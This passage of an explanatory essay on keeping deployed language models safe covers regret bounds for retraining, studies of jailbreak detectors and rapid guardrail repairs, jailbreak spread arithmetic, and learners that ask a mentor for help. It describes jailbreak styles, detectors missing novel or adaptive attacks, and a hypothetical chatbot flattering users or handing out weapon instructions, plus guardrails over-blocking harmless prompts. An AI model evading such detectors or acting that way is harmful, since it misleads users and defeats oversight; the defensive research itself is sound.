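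The square root comes from a standard proof about gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces its error. Let D be the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, G the steepest slope of the error, and η the size of each step. If the developer can retrain after every decision, then

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The first term is the regret from having to move from the starting parameters to the best ones, and it is larger when the steps are small. The second is the regret from adjusting too much after each decision, which grows with the step size. The step size that best balances the two is η = D/(G√T), which gives a regret of at most DG√T.

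The proof works only if the error is a convex function of the parameters, roughly, shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error has many separate valleys, and nobody has proved the bound for large language models. Christiano expected them to behave similarly in practice, as long as gradient descent can easily find a good model.

### What the bound allows

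Even if the bound held for language models, it would be too loose to guarantee much about rare failures. Suppose the constant multiple is 1, every failure adds ρ to the regret, and the developer retrains after every message, so that k is 1. If the model never learned to handle a failure that occurs once in a million messages, its regret would be ρT/1,000,000. This stays below the bound of ρ√T until T reaches a trillion messages, or 400 days of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. By then the model would have failed a million times.

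A developer that retrained once a day could treat each day's traffic as one large decision. Over a year, the bound would then allow as much damage as about 19 days (√365) on which every answer failed, or about 5% of all answers. Over four years, the share would fall to 2.6%. A real model should do far better, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The bound also doesn't restrict when the failures happen. A model could answer well for a year and then fail a thousand times in a row, and its average would hardly change. This is tolerable only in a low-stakes setting, because in a high-stakes one a few decisions can cause unacceptable damage, and retraining after the first may be too late.

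Developers can sometimes lower the stakes by limiting what a model can do. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report, and then the developers reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues think this setting is plausibly low-stakes, but they doubt that anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, partly because the training methods it relies on still need work.

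Retraining a public chatbot while it is in use can limit some harms but not others. If the chatbot starts flattering users, the developer can usually correct it before the harm becomes very large, but if it gives someone working weapon instructions, later training can't undo the disclosure. Even small harms can add up to a large one if the developer doesn't recognise them.

### Jailbreaks that change over ten months

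In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining can keep up with changing attacks. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, and trained a detector, a separate model that classifies each prompt as a jailbreak or harmless. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

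They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each version labelled the week's prompts, and the next version trained on those labels. Retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with the detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version of the detector to recognise most of the following week's. It also needed a good first version. When that version had only a week of human labels, weekly self-labelling still missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Correct labels would have reduced this to 0.2%. With monthly retraining, the detector missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% it missed with no retraining.

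The attacks were less varied than a total of 3,900 might lead readers to expect. About 3,000 of them combined different harmful requests with templates randomly sampled from just 76 on a jailbreak-sharing website. Piet and colleagues used votes on the site to estimate how popular each template was on a given day, so part of the change over time is simulated.

Jailbreaks also made up a sixth of the data, and they are presumably much rarer in most real traffic. The researchers found 54 jailbreaks, or about 1 in 365, among the roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts they had expected to be harmless. At that frequency, if a detector had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about a quarter of the prompts it labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, compared with about 1 in 200 in the benchmark. Retraining on these labels could teach the detector to block more and more harmless prompts.

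The researchers assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. If an adaptive attacker did evade it, the detector would label a harmful prompt harmless, and the next version would learn from that wrong label.

The detector also did poorly on jailbreaks very different from those in its training data. In tests on two kinds of automatically generated attack, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers.

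They built a second system, called active monitoring, for new attacks like these. It starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. A language model removes the harmful request from the prompt, and the system puts ten other harmful requests in its place, one at a time. If the answers include at least five different types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

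Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds of attack. It can detect an unfamiliar jailbreak because it tests what the prompt does to a model. But it can act only after the model has given a harmful answer and another classifier has flagged that answer. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add any new attacks to the detector's training data.

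### Repairs from a few examples

Once analysts have found a new attack, the developer wants to block other attacks of the same type without waiting for thousands of examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed early on that this is possible. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations for each strategy, and trained a classifier on the results. New attacks using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions of the strategies, such as one with a different code, succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

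Without the variations, 12% of attacks succeeded after the repair, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on the full set. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works might be able to design attacks that evade it.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) automated the search for new attacks as well. Their classifier flags prompts that look unlike its training data and then trains on them. It typically needed two small updates to reach its best performance against a new type of attack, though the slowest case took 38.

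*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updates its commercial guardrail, a small model that screens the prompts and answers of larger ones. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 related examples, roughly half of them harmless, and the system keeps mainly those that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The system trains a new guardrail on these and on data kept from earlier rounds. It releases the new version only if that version handles the new threat well and isn't much worse at handling the old ones.

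A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The researchers studied six of the threats in detail. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed threats and false alarms into one number, where 100 is perfect.

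| Threat | Guardrail before the six repairs | Guardrail after the six repairs | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 96 | 94 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 99 | 19 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 | 70 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 98 | 86 |
| Role play | 84 | 98 | 94 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58 | 97 | 93 |

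AdaptiveGuard did badly on both kinds of misinformation because the prompts looked ordinary, so it never flagged them and never trained on them. Sangfor learns of many such gaps from its customers. It also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning differs from anything in the training data, and staff check each group. (Some of these failures depend heavily on the company's rules. Another developer might not count the same statements about territorial sovereignty as misinformation.)

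The repairs could also reduce false alarms. The original guardrail blocked 67% of the harmless role-play prompts in the test, and the repair for role play brought this down to 1.7%.

Sangfor's researchers tested their own product, mostly on its own traffic. But the final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks that they recreated from published papers and hadn't used in training. This is good evidence that a developer can now repair a known weakness in about a day. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it has not been shown to help with failures that develop over a long conversation.

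All of these repairs change a separate classifier. Piet and colleagues say the main model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining a large model is slow and expensive.

Collecting 30 examples may also take a long time. If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would produce 30 cases in about three hours. A service that receives a million messages a day would need 300 days. Sangfor can sometimes avoid this wait for jailbreaks, because its staff also collect examples from security forums, research papers and their own tests.

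### The cost of delay

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak online. People use it 10 times on the first day, 20 times on the second, and twice as often each day after that. If the developer repairs the weakness after d days, the total number of uses is

10 × (2^d − 1)

| Time until the repair | Total uses |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 |
| 4 days | 150 |
| 7 days | 1,270 |
| 14 days | 163,830 |

Each extra day of delay slightly more than doubles the total number of uses. If use had stayed at 10 a day, a week's delay would have allowed only 70 uses. Use of a real jailbreak can't keep doubling forever, but a developer that responds early can stop the jailbreak before most people hear about it.

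The delay includes the time it takes to notice the jailbreak. Suppose the developer needs six days to notice it and one day to repair it. An instant repair would reduce the number of uses from 1,270 to 630, but noticing it after three days and still taking a day to repair it would reduce the number to 150. The 16 to 24 hours in Sangfor's figures start when staff begin confirming a threat, so they exclude any time before anyone noticed it.

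Whether a quick repair is good enough depends on what people do with the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues point out that speed helps most when someone needs a long series of answers to cause serious harm. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor first, because the developer may then notice the jailbreak before anyone uses it for something dangerous. If one answer can cause a disaster, even the 10 uses on the first day are too many.

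An attacker can also start again after each repair. UK AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to develop a jailbreak for one well-defended model. Suppose an attacker always needs seven hours after a repair to find the next jailbreak, and the developer notices each one immediately but needs 16 hours to repair it. The attacker would have a working jailbreak for 16 of every 23 hours, or about 70% of the time. Repairs would help much more if each one made the next jailbreak harder to find, or if the developer could ban the attacker.

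### Asking for help before a catastrophe

When a single failure is unacceptable, the model has to avoid it without first learning from an example. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do before it acts.

The learner's score on each decision is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these chances, so even small risks add up over many decisions. The standard approach of keeping average regret low isn't enough, because the total risk could still keep growing.

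Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. This holds even when the inputs are i.i.d., so a perfectly stable stream of prompts wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

They get a positive result by adding two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The second is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is fairly safe, meaning that the added risk is at most a constant multiple of the distance between the two situations.

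The learner then mostly follows its best guess about what the mentor would do. It occasionally asks for help at random, and it also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended its planned action in a sufficiently similar situation. As the number of decisions grows, the share on which it asks for help falls towards zero, and so does its added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

The added risk and the share of questions may fall extremely slowly, though. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table leaves out logarithmic factors, which make the actual bounds somewhat worse.

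| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Increase in decisions that halves the bound on added risk | Increase in decisions that halves the bound on the share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| 10 | 2 million times | 4 trillion times |

Describing a prompt would probably take far more than ten numbers. The bounds are for the worst case, so a real learner might need much less help, but a developer would have little reason to expect that from the bounds alone. If ChatGPT had asked for help on one message in 1,000 in mid-2025, people would have had to answer 2.5 million questions a day while users waited.

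The learner also needs a good measure of similarity, which is difficult to get. In Sangfor's training data on gambling, the harmful and harmless requests share a topic and have similar wording, and differ only in what the person is asking for. A learner that measured similarity by wording could treat a dangerous request as familiar and answer it without asking for help.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to a learner that must also do its job well, in an environment where its actions can have permanent effects. Some definitions of regret compare the learner with a better one only from the situation the learner has already reached. After an irreversible disaster, every available action may be equally bad, so the learner's regret under these definitions would stop growing. Plaut and colleagues instead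 compare the learner with a mentor who started in the same place and may have avoided the disaster.

With this stricter definition, they prove that the learner's average regret and its share of questions can both still fall towards zero. Their bound on regret becomes much weaker as situations take more numbers to describe. Both papers measure the learner against its mentor, so their results don't guarantee that it will avoid mistakes the mentor would make. If a developer's reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer in the logs, they probably couldn't warn the model about it either.
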